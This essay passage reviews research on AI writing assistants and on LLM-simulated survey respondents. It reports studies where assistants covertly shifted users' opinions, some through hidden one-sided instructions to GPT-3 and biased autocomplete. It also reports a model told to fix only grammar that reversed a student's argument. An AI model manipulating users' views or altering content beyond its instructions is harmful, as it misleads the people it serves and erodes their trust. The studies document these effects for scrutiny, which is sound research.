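*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing the model. The study asked 1,501 British adults about three political proposals each. For every proposal, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own paragraph from one of these three inputs, and participants could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers.

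As the model predicts, distortion shrank when the assistant had more information. Across 20 scales from 0 to 100, ratings of the assisted paragraph differed from ratings of the same person's own paragraph by an average of 10.5 points when the assistant had only the agreement score. When the assistant had the full paragraph, the average difference was 6.0 points if it was asked to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 if it was asked to "rewrite" it.

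Unexplained preferences cannot account for all of the distortion. Bullet points brought the difference down only to 10.2, although they contained the writer's reasons. About half of the distortion remained even when the assistant had a full paragraph to work from, which should leave an ideal assistant with little to guess. The assistants also pushed text towards a style of their own, as one would expect if post-training narrows a model's output. Not all of this is a loss to the writer, since the scales include clarity and informativeness, and the assisted paragraphs scored higher on both.

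Participants edited the assistant's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were tiny. In 63% of cases they preferred it to the paragraph they had already written themselves, so they weren't just saving themselves work. About half of those who preferred the assistant's version said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

That answer is a problem for Castro and colleagues, who define a person's preference as what they would write alone. When people find it hard to put their views into words, an assistant's draft may represent them better than their own. Röttger and colleagues' measure has the same weakness, because it compares the assisted text with the writer's own paragraph, not the writer's beliefs.

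Still, participants accepted changes that they said they did not want. Asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make their political views seem more extreme, they gave an average rating of 35 out of 100, yet the assisted paragraphs did this. Röttger and colleagues then warned some of a new group of 669 writers about such effects. The warning changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred, and the researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. It may be too early to rule it out, though, because a writer could believe a warning about what AI tends to do without noticing the change in their own paragraph.

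### Losing one's style

An assistant can keep a person's position without expressing it the way they would have. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared the revisions.

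The students changed little, and their changes went in different directions. The models replaced far more of the vocabulary and shifted the meaning of all the essays in a similar direction. When asked for general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, replacing first-person stories with impersonal argument. When asked for only the necessary corrections, they still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

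Showing the model how a person writes might prevent this. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested six models on emails, news articles, blogs and forum posts by 400 ordinary authors. Each model received five samples of an author's writing and a summary of another text by the same author, and had to write a text from the summary in that author's style. Because the summary fixed the content, the test isolates style from opinion. Wang and colleagues judged the results with software trained to recognise authors, a comparison of measurable style features, and an AI-text detector.

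The models came fairly close on news and email, where convention dictates much of the style, but did poorly on blogs and forums, where more of the style is personal. Adding more samples helped only a little. Real texts do contain detectable signs of their author, since the program that decides whether two passages share an author was right 88% to 91% of the time on them. But the recognition software was trained on an average of 26 to 252 texts per author, depending on the collection, so five samples may be too few.

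Wang and colleagues also ran every model at a temperature of 0, which makes an unusual voice less likely. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at imitation.

Autocomplete suggestions can also make different groups of people write more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans and gave a random subset of each group suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Participants wrote in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

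With suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. The change was partly in content, such as which foods they named, and partly in style, as they described their own food and festivals more as a Western visitor might. The suggestions also saved the Americans more effort, which fits Castro and colleagues' prediction that people far from the default get less out of an assistant. The experiment shows writers losing some of what marks their culture. However, because it compared groups of different people, it can't show what any one of them would have written without suggestions, and the smallest group had only 24 members.

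### Losing one's opinion

Abdulhai and colleagues also found changes to what the essays claimed. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and that perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. A student skimming the corrected text for typos could easily miss these changes.

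In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users, who let the model write much of the text, than among people without access. The heavy users also said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else.

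The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People without a firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, so the model did not necessarily cause all of the extra neutrality. Participants who used it mainly for information or advice wrote essays that resembled those of people without access.

This differs from Röttger and colleagues' result, in which assisted writers seemed 4.5 points *more* extreme and 7.8 points more confident, probably because the assistants had different information. Their participants had always told the assistant which side they were on, and it wrote a firm case for that side. A model given only the question about money and happiness tends to cover both sides. An assistant can therefore make a mild opinion either more extreme or more neutral, so Castro and colleagues'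 single default in the middle of the population is too simple for political writing.

Readers also have trouble separating style from opinion. In Röttger and colleagues' data, writers who came across as more confident also came across as more extreme, with a correlation of 0.60. An assistant can therefore make a person's view seem stronger just by removing their hesitation. This makes the exaggeration hard to fix. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce it. Exaggeration fell by 55% when several paragraphs were generated and the one predicted to distort the writer's position least was automatically selected, but writers then seemed less confident and less clear than with ordinary assistance. The share of cases in which writers preferred the assistant's paragraph to their own also fell, from 59% to 49%.

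Writers can profit from the distortion. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 new readers 20 pence per round to keep or entrust to the writer of a paragraph. The readers entrusted about 1.6 pence more to AI-assisted writers. The advantage was largest where the assistant had changed readers' impressions the most.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Castro and colleagues assume that a user's preference stays the same during writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had already found evidence against this. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The model had hidden instructions to either favour or oppose social media.

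Participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the side that their assistant favoured. The average opinion in their posts moved by half a standard deviation. Haste explains part of this, but even among people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences, the average moved by about a third of a standard deviation. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Survey opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, so the assistant changed what people wrote more than what they said they believed.

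Jakesch and colleagues did not measure opinions before the task, but a later study did. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) explains that in the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with AI suggestions in favour of it. The opinions of those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

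In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group did not move. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them afterwards made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

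The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions at all, so measuring how much AI text ends up in a document would miss some of the influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, offers a partial explanation. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions determined which ideas they considered. Ruth might agree that refugees ease labour shortages, accept the sentence, build her letter around it and never bring up the Gospel of Matthew.

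All of these assistants were deliberately made one-sided, and ordinary ones are less so. In Jakesch and colleagues' early trials, GPT-3 followed writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction to keep it on its assigned side. An assistant without such instructions would probably follow a writer with a clear opinion and influence an undecided one more. The experiments also don't show whether the changes last, since Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects.

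Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Doing so should protect his thoughts better than it protects the finished text. Participants in Röttger and colleagues' study also wrote their own paragraph first, and in most cases they still preferred the assistant's.

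## Simulating 1,052 Americans from interviews and surveys

Park and colleagues paid 1,052 American adults $60 each to complete a two-hour interview with an AI system and answer a long series of survey questions. They then had a language model predict each person's survey answers from different amounts of information about that person.

The 2024 version of the study used GPT-4o and became known for finding that simulated respondents matched participants' original answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. Anthis and colleagues repeat this figure in *Position* (2025), a defence of research with simulated respondents. Such a ratio makes weak predictions look better than they are. On the current data, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%. The current version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and reports plain accuracy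 next to the retest figure. Its title is also more modest than an earlier one, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*.

### The interviews and the withheld answers

An AI voice called Isabella conducted the interviews in the summer of 2024. Researchers outside the team had written the script for the American Voices Project, a study of life in the United States, so it was not tailored to the survey questions the model later had to predict. The script starts with the person's life story, then covers family, work, health, money, politics and religion. Isabella asked an average of 82 follow-up questions per interview, and participants spoke about 6,500 words each. The script allows just over ten minutes in total for voting, political views and party, and less than three for religion.

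Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' backgrounds and opinions. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

Claude Opus 5.5 received one of five kinds of information about a person:

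- a demographic prompt with age, gender, race, party and political ideology
- a short paragraph in which participants described themselves
- the interview transcript
- the person's other survey answers
- the transcript and the survey answers together

The model was not trained on the study's data. It was instructed to answer exactly as each person would, and only exact matches counted as correct.

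When Park and colleagues gave the model a person's survey answers, they removed the ones it had to predict but left in answers to related questions. For example, when predicting someone's view of sex before marriage, the model had access to that person's view of sex between teenagers aged 14 to 16. This makes the test easier than predicting an opinion on a new subject. In the older GPT-4o analysis, removing the whole block of related questions lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 60.2% among 100 participants.

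The interview also overlapped with the survey. Park and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and human checks to compare all 54,694 pairs of interview and GSS questions, and dropped 27 GSS questions that the interview had more or less covered. These included the person's religion, how religious they are and which party they identify with. The model therefore gets no credit in the results below for repeating that Ruth is a Catholic and a Republican. Including the 27 questions would have raised the interview-based accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%.

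### Accuracy on the General Social Survey

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy on 150 questions |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Demographic prompt | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned model, demographics only | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
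| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic prompt was barely more accurate than using no information about the individual. Adding the interview and survey answers raised accuracy by 12.4 points, closing about 65% of the 19.1-point gap between the demographic prompt and the retest.

Some of that success may come from predicting how people answered that day rather than how they usually answer. When Park and colleagues compared the same predictions with the answers people gave two weeks later, accuracy from the combined information fell to 70.7%, while accuracy from demographics hardly changed. By the same calculation, the combined information then closes only 54% of the gap. Survey answers from one sitting are probably all affected by the same temporary mood or habit of answering. Accuracy fell by less than a point for predictions from the interview alone and by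 1.6 points for those from survey answers alone.

Participants wrote the self-written paragraph as they might describe themselves to a stranger. One example in the study mentions New York, sport, travel and a close family, but not politics or religion. Such a paragraph describes the person but leaves out most of the topics the GSS covers. People who introduce themselves to an assistant in a few lines may leave out the same topics.

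Information about the participants made more difference than the choice of model. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 added about 4 points, whether the model had demographics or the combined information. Letting Opus 5.5 reason for longer before answering made no difference. The version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned on other participants' answers also benefited from more information, gaining 13 points when it had interviews and survey answers instead of demographics.

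Park and colleagues also trained decision trees, a conventional statistical method, on survey answers and demographics. The trees reached 72.6%, 3.3 points better than Opus 5.5 with survey answers alone. To reach that score, they needed about 840 other people's answers to each question, and with 200 they fell to 69.8%. Opus 5.5, however, can attempt a question that nobody has answered yet.

A pollster who needs only the totals has little use for these simulations when a public survey has already asked the question. The published 2022 GSS matched the participants' overall distribution of answers more closely than any of the simulations did. But it can't be used to distinguish one participant from another, and predicting its most common answer for everyone was right only 56.3% of the time on the questions the surveys shared.

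Two further tests come closer to measuring an individual residual. Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 answer without any information about the person to get its generic answers. With a demographic prompt, its predictions agreed with the generic answer 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, they agreed with the generic answer 64% of the time and with the person 73%. The second test covered cases where the model's answer with the interview and survey information differed from its answer with the demographic prompt. In those cases, the answer based on the richer information matched the person 64% of the time, while the demographic answer matched in only about a quarter of cases.

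### Religious and political questions

Park and colleagues sorted the questions into themes. The next table gives accuracy, with Cohen's kappa in brackets. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Theme (number of questions) | Demographic prompt | Interview | Survey answers | Both | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and votes (67) | 62% (0.16) | 67% (0.28) | 69% (0.36) | 71% (0.41) | 78% (0.56) |
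| Social and moral attitudes (30) | 61% (0.16) | 65% (0.27) | 68% (0.37) | 69% (0.40) | 79% (0.62) |
| Self-descriptions, including religious identity (18) | 45% (0.10) | 66% (0.45) | 62% (0.39) | 68% (0.49) | 76% (0.63) |
| Facts and behaviour (35) | 65% (0.08) | 80% (0.46) | 76% (0.33) | 81% (0.49) | 85% (0.63) |

The political result is the study's strongest evidence that a model can recover part of an individual residual. The demographic prompt already included the person's party and ideology, so the rise from 62% to 71% must come from differences between people with the same labels.

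The evidence on religion is weaker because the demographic prompt did not mention religion. Some of the gain on religious identity may come just from learning which category a person belongs to, such as Catholics who go to Mass. A prompt that included denomination and church attendance would have been a fairer comparison.

Whether the interview or survey answers predicted better depended on the section of the GSS. The interview did better by 3.6 points in the section on religion, class and well-being. Survey answers did better on gender, sexuality and family (3.2 points), confidence in institutions (2.6), civil liberties (2.1), and public spending and politics (0.8, a difference small enough to be chance). Combining the two beat either source alone in every section. The interview's lead in the section that includes religion may not come mainly from the religion questions. Park and colleagues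 list results for single questions, such as those on prayer and the Bible, only for the older GPT-4o simulations.

### Finding an answer and working one out

Sometimes the model can find the answer in the transcript even though the interviewer never asked the question. Park and colleagues call this direct retrieval. In their example, someone asked about their health mentions being too ill to work, which also answers a question about employment. In other cases the model has to infer the answer. For instance, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, because most full-time students have no job.

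To see how often each is possible, they had Opus 5.5 check 200 transcripts against all 150 questions. The transcripts directly answered 10.5% of the questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to another 31%. They directly answered only 2% of political questions and 1% of social and moral ones. Even counting inference, they covered only about a quarter of the questions in these two themes, compared with 72% of the questions about how people describe themselves. That explains much of why interviews predict self-descriptions well and opinions less well. The same model did the labelling and the predicting, so these percentages partly reflect what Opus 5.5 can detect in a transcript.

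Inferences about opinions vary in quality. The model had grounds to infer one participant's view of a school prayer ruling from the remark that "nobody should be able to dictate how you live your life", a personal principle that bears directly on the question. For another participant's view of the death penalty, the grounds were a self-description as "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations". That is still an inference from a political label, even though the participant supplied it.

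A transcript of Ruth's interview would give the model both kinds of evidence. Her remarks about the Republican Party would suggest a low answer on refugee admissions, while her years of teaching English would suggest a high one. Unless she stated her view, the prediction would depend on which the model weighted more.

Even on questions that the transcript neither answered nor clearly implied, predictions from the interview were about 5 points more accurate than predictions from the demographic prompt. Retrieval and clear inference therefore don't explain all of the interview's advantage, and Park and colleagues don't know what explains the rest.

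### How much of the interview the model needs

Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of the questions and answers from every transcript. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the remaining fifth preserved 74% of the full interview's advantage over the demographic prompt. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary preserved 91% of that advantage. The content of the interviews therefore mattered much more than the wording, at least for predicting survey answers.

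The deletion test does not show that a 24-minute interview would do as well. A random fifth of a two-hour conversation still touches on many subjects and includes things people may say only after an hour of talking. The average loss is small, but the loss may still be large for some people. If Ruth mentioned her English classes in only one answer, the deletion would have an 80% chance of removing that answer, which is the best clue to why she disagrees with her party.

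### Eight distortions

Simulations that predict individuals accurately can still form an unrealistic population. Park and colleagues therefore compared the simulated and real participants as groups, using eight measures of problems that earlier studies had found in simulations. The last column shows how far the interview and survey answers moved the result towards the human value, compared with the demographic prompt.

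| Measure | Demographic prompt | Interview and survey answers | Fine-tuned on both | Real participants | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between the distributions of answers, in steps on the answer scale | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 | 49% |
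| Strength of correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of all variation that lies along one dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1 | 46% |
| Excess of self-interested choices in the games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.013 | −4% |

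Richer information closed the gaps by a median of 53.5%, and fine-tuning closed them by a median of 69.3%. The fine-tuned model's ratio of 1.0 for experimental effects is less impressive than it looks, because the model had trained on other participants' answers to the same experiments, and in one of them it predicted no effect where people had shown a clear one.

The second row measures variance reduction as the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones. This ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.87. Some of the remaining narrowing is expected, since the decision trees had a similar ratio of 0.85. Accuracy rose along with the spread, so the extra variety was not just noise. GPT-4o's answers were noisier. With a demographic prompt, they had 0.94 of the human spread, far more than those of Opus 5.5, but only 56.2% of them were right.

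Ideological sorting, measured in the sixth row, matters more for someone like Ruth. Among real participants, the average correlation between an attitude and their own ideology was 0.26, which leaves plenty of room for liberals with some conservative opinions and conservatives with some liberal ones. In the simulations, the correlation was 0.57 with a demographic prompt, 0.43 with the two-hour interview, and 0.38 with both the interview and a long survey. Even with both sources, the simulated Americans' attitudes followed their ideology more closely than the real participants' did. The simulations had almost no overall lean to the left or right, so a check for political bias alone would not detect this.

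### Where the extra information did not help

In the games, participants decided what to do with real money. In one, four people each received $4 and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and split equally. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions had an average error of 0.27 with the demographic prompt and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

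Richer information produced a small gain that the average error does not show. Within each game, the average correlation across people rose from 0.04 with the demographic prompt to 0.11 with both the interview and survey answers, but the retest correlation was 0.44. The model also stayed close to its generic behaviour. It put 50% of its money into the pot with no information about the person and an average of 56% with both sources, while real participants put in 74%. Richer information brought the overall level much closer to the human one only in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate.

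No participant's transcript directly stated how they would play, and Opus 5.5 found grounds for an inference in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding records of people's behavior.

The benefits were also uneven across groups. With the demographic prompt, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups. The combined information reduced this gap to 5.2 points, the same as the difference in how consistently these groups repeated their own answers, and made moderates the hardest to predict. But the gap between religious attendance groups grew from 2.7 points with the demographic prompt to 3.9 with the combined information and 4.8 with the interview alone. Participants' own consistency also differed by 3.9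 points between attendance groups, which may partly explain the larger gap.

The sample may make prediction look slightly easier than it is. About 400 people completed the first round but not the second, and they were somewhat more religious and socially conservative than those who completed both. Predictions for them were about 4 points less accurate, with or without the richer information, which improved accuracy almost as much for them as for the others.

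Anyone who can interview Ruth for two hours could ask her about refugees directly. Park and colleagues accept that such detailed data is expensive to collect, and recommend collecting it when researchers expect to use the same simulations for many purposes. Once the data exists, running the model for all 244 predictions about one person costs $1.91 at list prices.

Several of the researchers have a commercial interest in such uses. Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein co-founded Simile, which develops AI simulations of human behaviour, and Robb Willer holds equity in it. Jonne Kamphorst co-founded Prior Foundry, which simulates populations. The team designed the study, collected the data and ran the initial analyses before either company existed, but revised the work afterwards. As data collection began, they publicly registered their plan to compare interviews with demographic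 prompts. The plan did not include the survey, combined and fine-tuned versions, or the eight distortion measures. They have released their code and overall results. Other academics can apply for the survey answers and the model's predictions, but the interviews remain private.

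## Testing digital twins on 164 new outcomes

Park and colleagues predicted answers to one long-established survey, often from answers to similar questions. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies on another group of Americans, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and found that detailed information about a person hardly improved the predictions. Their simulated respondents, which they call digital twins, had an accuracy of 0.748 with about 500 of a person's earlier answers as input, and 0.746 with only demographics.

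### What the twins knew

The earlier answers came from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset that surveyed 2,058 Americans in four sessions lasting almost two and a half hours in total. Of the 500 questions, 279 measured personality, 85 cognitive ability and 34 economic preferences. Another 48 tested for well-known biases in judgement, 40 concerned pricing and 14 were demographic.

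Twins built from these answers had already reached 72% accuracy on questions held back from the same dataset. That was 88% of the accuracy with which participants matched their own earlier answers when retested. But Toubia and colleagues had not compared these twins with twins built only from demographics.

Peng and colleagues made that comparison using an unusually full demographic prompt. It covered religion, religious attendance, party, political ideology, age, sex, race, education, income and five other facts. Ruth's prompt would already include that she is a Catholic who goes to Mass every week and supports the Republicans, so any improvement over it has to come from something those labels leave out.

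Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people from the original panel took part in at least one of the new studies. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in each person's place, using the same randomly assigned versions. Peng and colleagues had publicly registered the 164 outcomes and the main performance measures beforehand. They looked for distortions only afterwards, so those findings are exploratory.

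### More accurate rankings, equally inaccurate answers

Peng and colleagues scored accuracy by distance, with partial credit for near misses.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

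The difference between the first two accuracy figures is small enough to be due to chance. Random answers already score 0.629, because few of them are at the opposite end of the scale from the real answer.

The prompts differ more clearly in their correlations, though even the highest, 0.197, is low. At that level, the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers. Some of that 4% may not come from knowledge of the person. The model reached a correlation of 0.080 with no personal information, because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question and the model's answers changed with the version.

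Peng and colleagues give an example of how the correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate how much they feel a lack of control, on a scale from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4. With demographics alone, the model might answer 3 for both, which is off by one point each time. With the full information, it might answer 3 and 5, which is still off by one point each time but puts the two people in the right order. In the real data for this question, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

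Such a ranking could be somewhat useful to someone who wants to know which voters are most open to a policy, but it is much less useful for finding out what Ruth thinks. If every twin's answer is one point too high, a researcher who has some real answers can subtract the point, but this works only if the ranking is already good.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twins could replace some of the people in a study. To be useful in an experiment, a twin has to predict whether a person will respond more or less strongly than others in the same condition, which is a kind of individual residual. In 12 behavioural studies reconstructed from the Twin-2K-500 data, the twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about who differed from the average. Newer models and richer information improved some results but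 did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

### Insufficient individuation and stereotyping

Peng and colleagues also measured how far the twins' answers were from three other sets of answers, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1. On average, twins with full information were:

- 0.252 from the real person's answers
- 0.175 from the model's generic answers
- 0.132 from the answers of twins that knew only demographics

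Peng and colleagues call the twins' closeness to the generic answers *insufficient individuation*. The twins also varied less than the people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers call the twins' closeness to the demographic answers *stereotyping*, and conclude that the model relied on demographics rather than on the large amount of other information it had.

The distances alone do not establish that. Suppose people who match on all 14 demographic facts still differ from one another with a variance of 100, and the remaining 486 answers can explain a fifth of that variance. The best possible predictions would then have an average squared distance of 20 from the group's average and 80 from the real answers. They would look like stereotypes even though no better predictions could be made from the available information. With squared distances, the best predictions are closer to the person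 than to the group only when the 486 answers explain more than half of the variance that the demographics leave unexplained. Peng and colleagues used plain distances, but the same problem arises.

To test how much the 500 answers could have revealed, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a decision-tree method similar to the one Park and colleagues used, on other participants' real answers for 106 outcomes. Even with 650 people in the training data and all the earlier answers as input, the correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. Its accuracy, like the twins', was only slightly better with the full information than with demographics alone.

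GPT-4.1 was given no answers to the new questions, yet its correlation matched that of XGBoost trained on about 180 people. Its accuracy only matched that of XGBoost trained on about 75. GPT-4.1 could have made better use of the information it was given, but much of its weakness comes from the limits of that information. Training on more than 650 people might still reveal patterns that this sample was too small to show.

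### Political questions and people away from the middle

Correlations were lower on political outcomes than on others, and also lower where one answer was more socially respectable. The political correlations may be lower partly because the 500 questions covered party and ideology but had no section on policy opinions. When Park and colleagues predicted a political answer from survey data, they gave the model dozens of the same person's other political answers.

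The twins' average answers also differed from people's in a consistent direction. They expressed more willingness to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone, more trust in people, and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring. When a person's 500 answers gave no clear guidance on a question, these tendencies of the base model probably shaped the twin's answer.

The twins tended to be more accurate for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A weekly churchgoer like Ruth belongs to a group they represent less well. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

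This seems to conflict with the interview study, where moderates were the hardest to predict once the model had the richest information. The scoring may explain some of the difference. Peng and colleagues' formula gives a twin a lower score the further its answer is from the person's own. If people with strong views use the ends of a scale more often, a twin that stays near the middle will score poorly for them. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the GSS, so a near miss scored the same as a large error. Neither team tested this explanation.

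### Why the interview study found a larger gain

| | Park and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Richest information | Two-hour interview and answers to related survey questions | 500 answers, mostly on personality, cognition and judgement |
| Demographic prompt | 5 facts, including party and ideology but not religion | 14 facts, including party, ideology, religion and attendance |
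| What the model predicted | 150 established survey questions | 164 outcomes from 19 new studies |
| Main model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-4.1 |
| Accuracy measure | Exact matches | Distance |
| Accuracy, demographics to richest information | 60.4% to 72.8% | 0.746 to 0.748 |

Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations partly because they calculated them across questions for each person. Park and colleagues have since published correlations across people too, and these are much lower. For the five main personality traits, predictions from the interview had a correlation of 0.83 across traits within each person, but 0.56 across people. For the money games, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.11.

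Correlations within a person can make weak predictions look good. With a demographic prompt, the within-person correlation for personality was 0.73, but the average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) also found medium to large correlations within a person in the Twin-2K-500 data. Most correlations across people, however, were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline.

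But the choice of correlation does not remove the gap between the two large studies. On GSS questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues' predictions from the interview and survey answers had a correlation of 0.64 *across people*, compared with 0.76 for the participants' own retest. Their type of correlation corrects for coarse answer options and is usually somewhat higher than the ordinary kind, but 0.64 is still far above the other study's 0.197.

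The accuracy measure does not explain the gap either. When Park and colleagues scored personality by distance, the richer information reduced the average error from 0.65 to 0.47.

The weaker demographic prompt probably explains some of the gain in the interview study, especially on religion. It explains less of the nine-point gain on politics, because that prompt included party and ideology.

Both teams tested other base models. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, as well as a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. The original GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 did best, with a correlation of only 0.232. In the interview study, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 improved predictions based on demographics about as much as those based on richer personal information, so a better model did not make the richer information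 much more valuable.

A model from late 2026 might do better on Peng and colleagues' questions, and this would be cheap to check because their data are public. In *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations*, Venkat, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reran all 19 studies on 300 twins with GPT-5 mini for about $60. They found that 99.6% of the answers fitted the questionnaires at the first attempt, but they didn't check whether the answers matched the real people's answers.

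Survey answers alone predicted the GSS as well as the interview did, so the interview format was not decisive. The best-supported explanation is that Park and colleagues' information was more relevant to the outcomes they predicted than Peng and colleagues' was. Park and colleagues' decision trees rose from 62.1% accuracy with five demographic facts to 72.6% with survey answers, whereas Peng and colleagues' trees hardly improved. The trees involve no language model, yet they show the same contrast as the simulations. Removing the questions most closely related to the predicted outcomes also lowered the accuracy of Park and colleagues' older GPT-4o simulations by about four points.

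The age of the questions may matter too. The GSS has run for decades, and language models have probably seen many of its published results. Peng and colleagues found signs of this kind of familiarity in their own study, where the twins showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. Familiarity with overall GSS results would also improve predictions from the demographic prompt, so it cannot easily explain the gain from richer information, though familiarity with which GSS answers tend to occur together might explain part of it.

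Unlike Park and colleagues, Peng and colleagues give no retest figure for their outcomes. If people's reactions to an unfamiliar scenario change from week to week, no amount of information would make the twins' answers correlate almost perfectly with theirs.

### Simulated respondents from German panel data

A German study shows how much easier prediction becomes when the known and withheld answers come from the same survey. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used the Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed people in Germany since 1984. They randomly set aside 183 questions to predict for 500 participants in its 2023 survey, and gave three open models up to 766 of each person's other answers.

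Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 0.788, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation across people, 0.590. With 38 demographic facts, that version of Qwen 3 had a correlation of 0.299 and an accuracy of 0.717. The other answers nearly doubled the correlation and raised the accuracy to 0.767.

Kinzinger and Hartmann also tested a version of Qwen 3 that answered without reasoning first. It was 10.8 percentage points more accurate with the full information about a person than with none. The corresponding gain in Peng and colleagues' study was 1.4 points.

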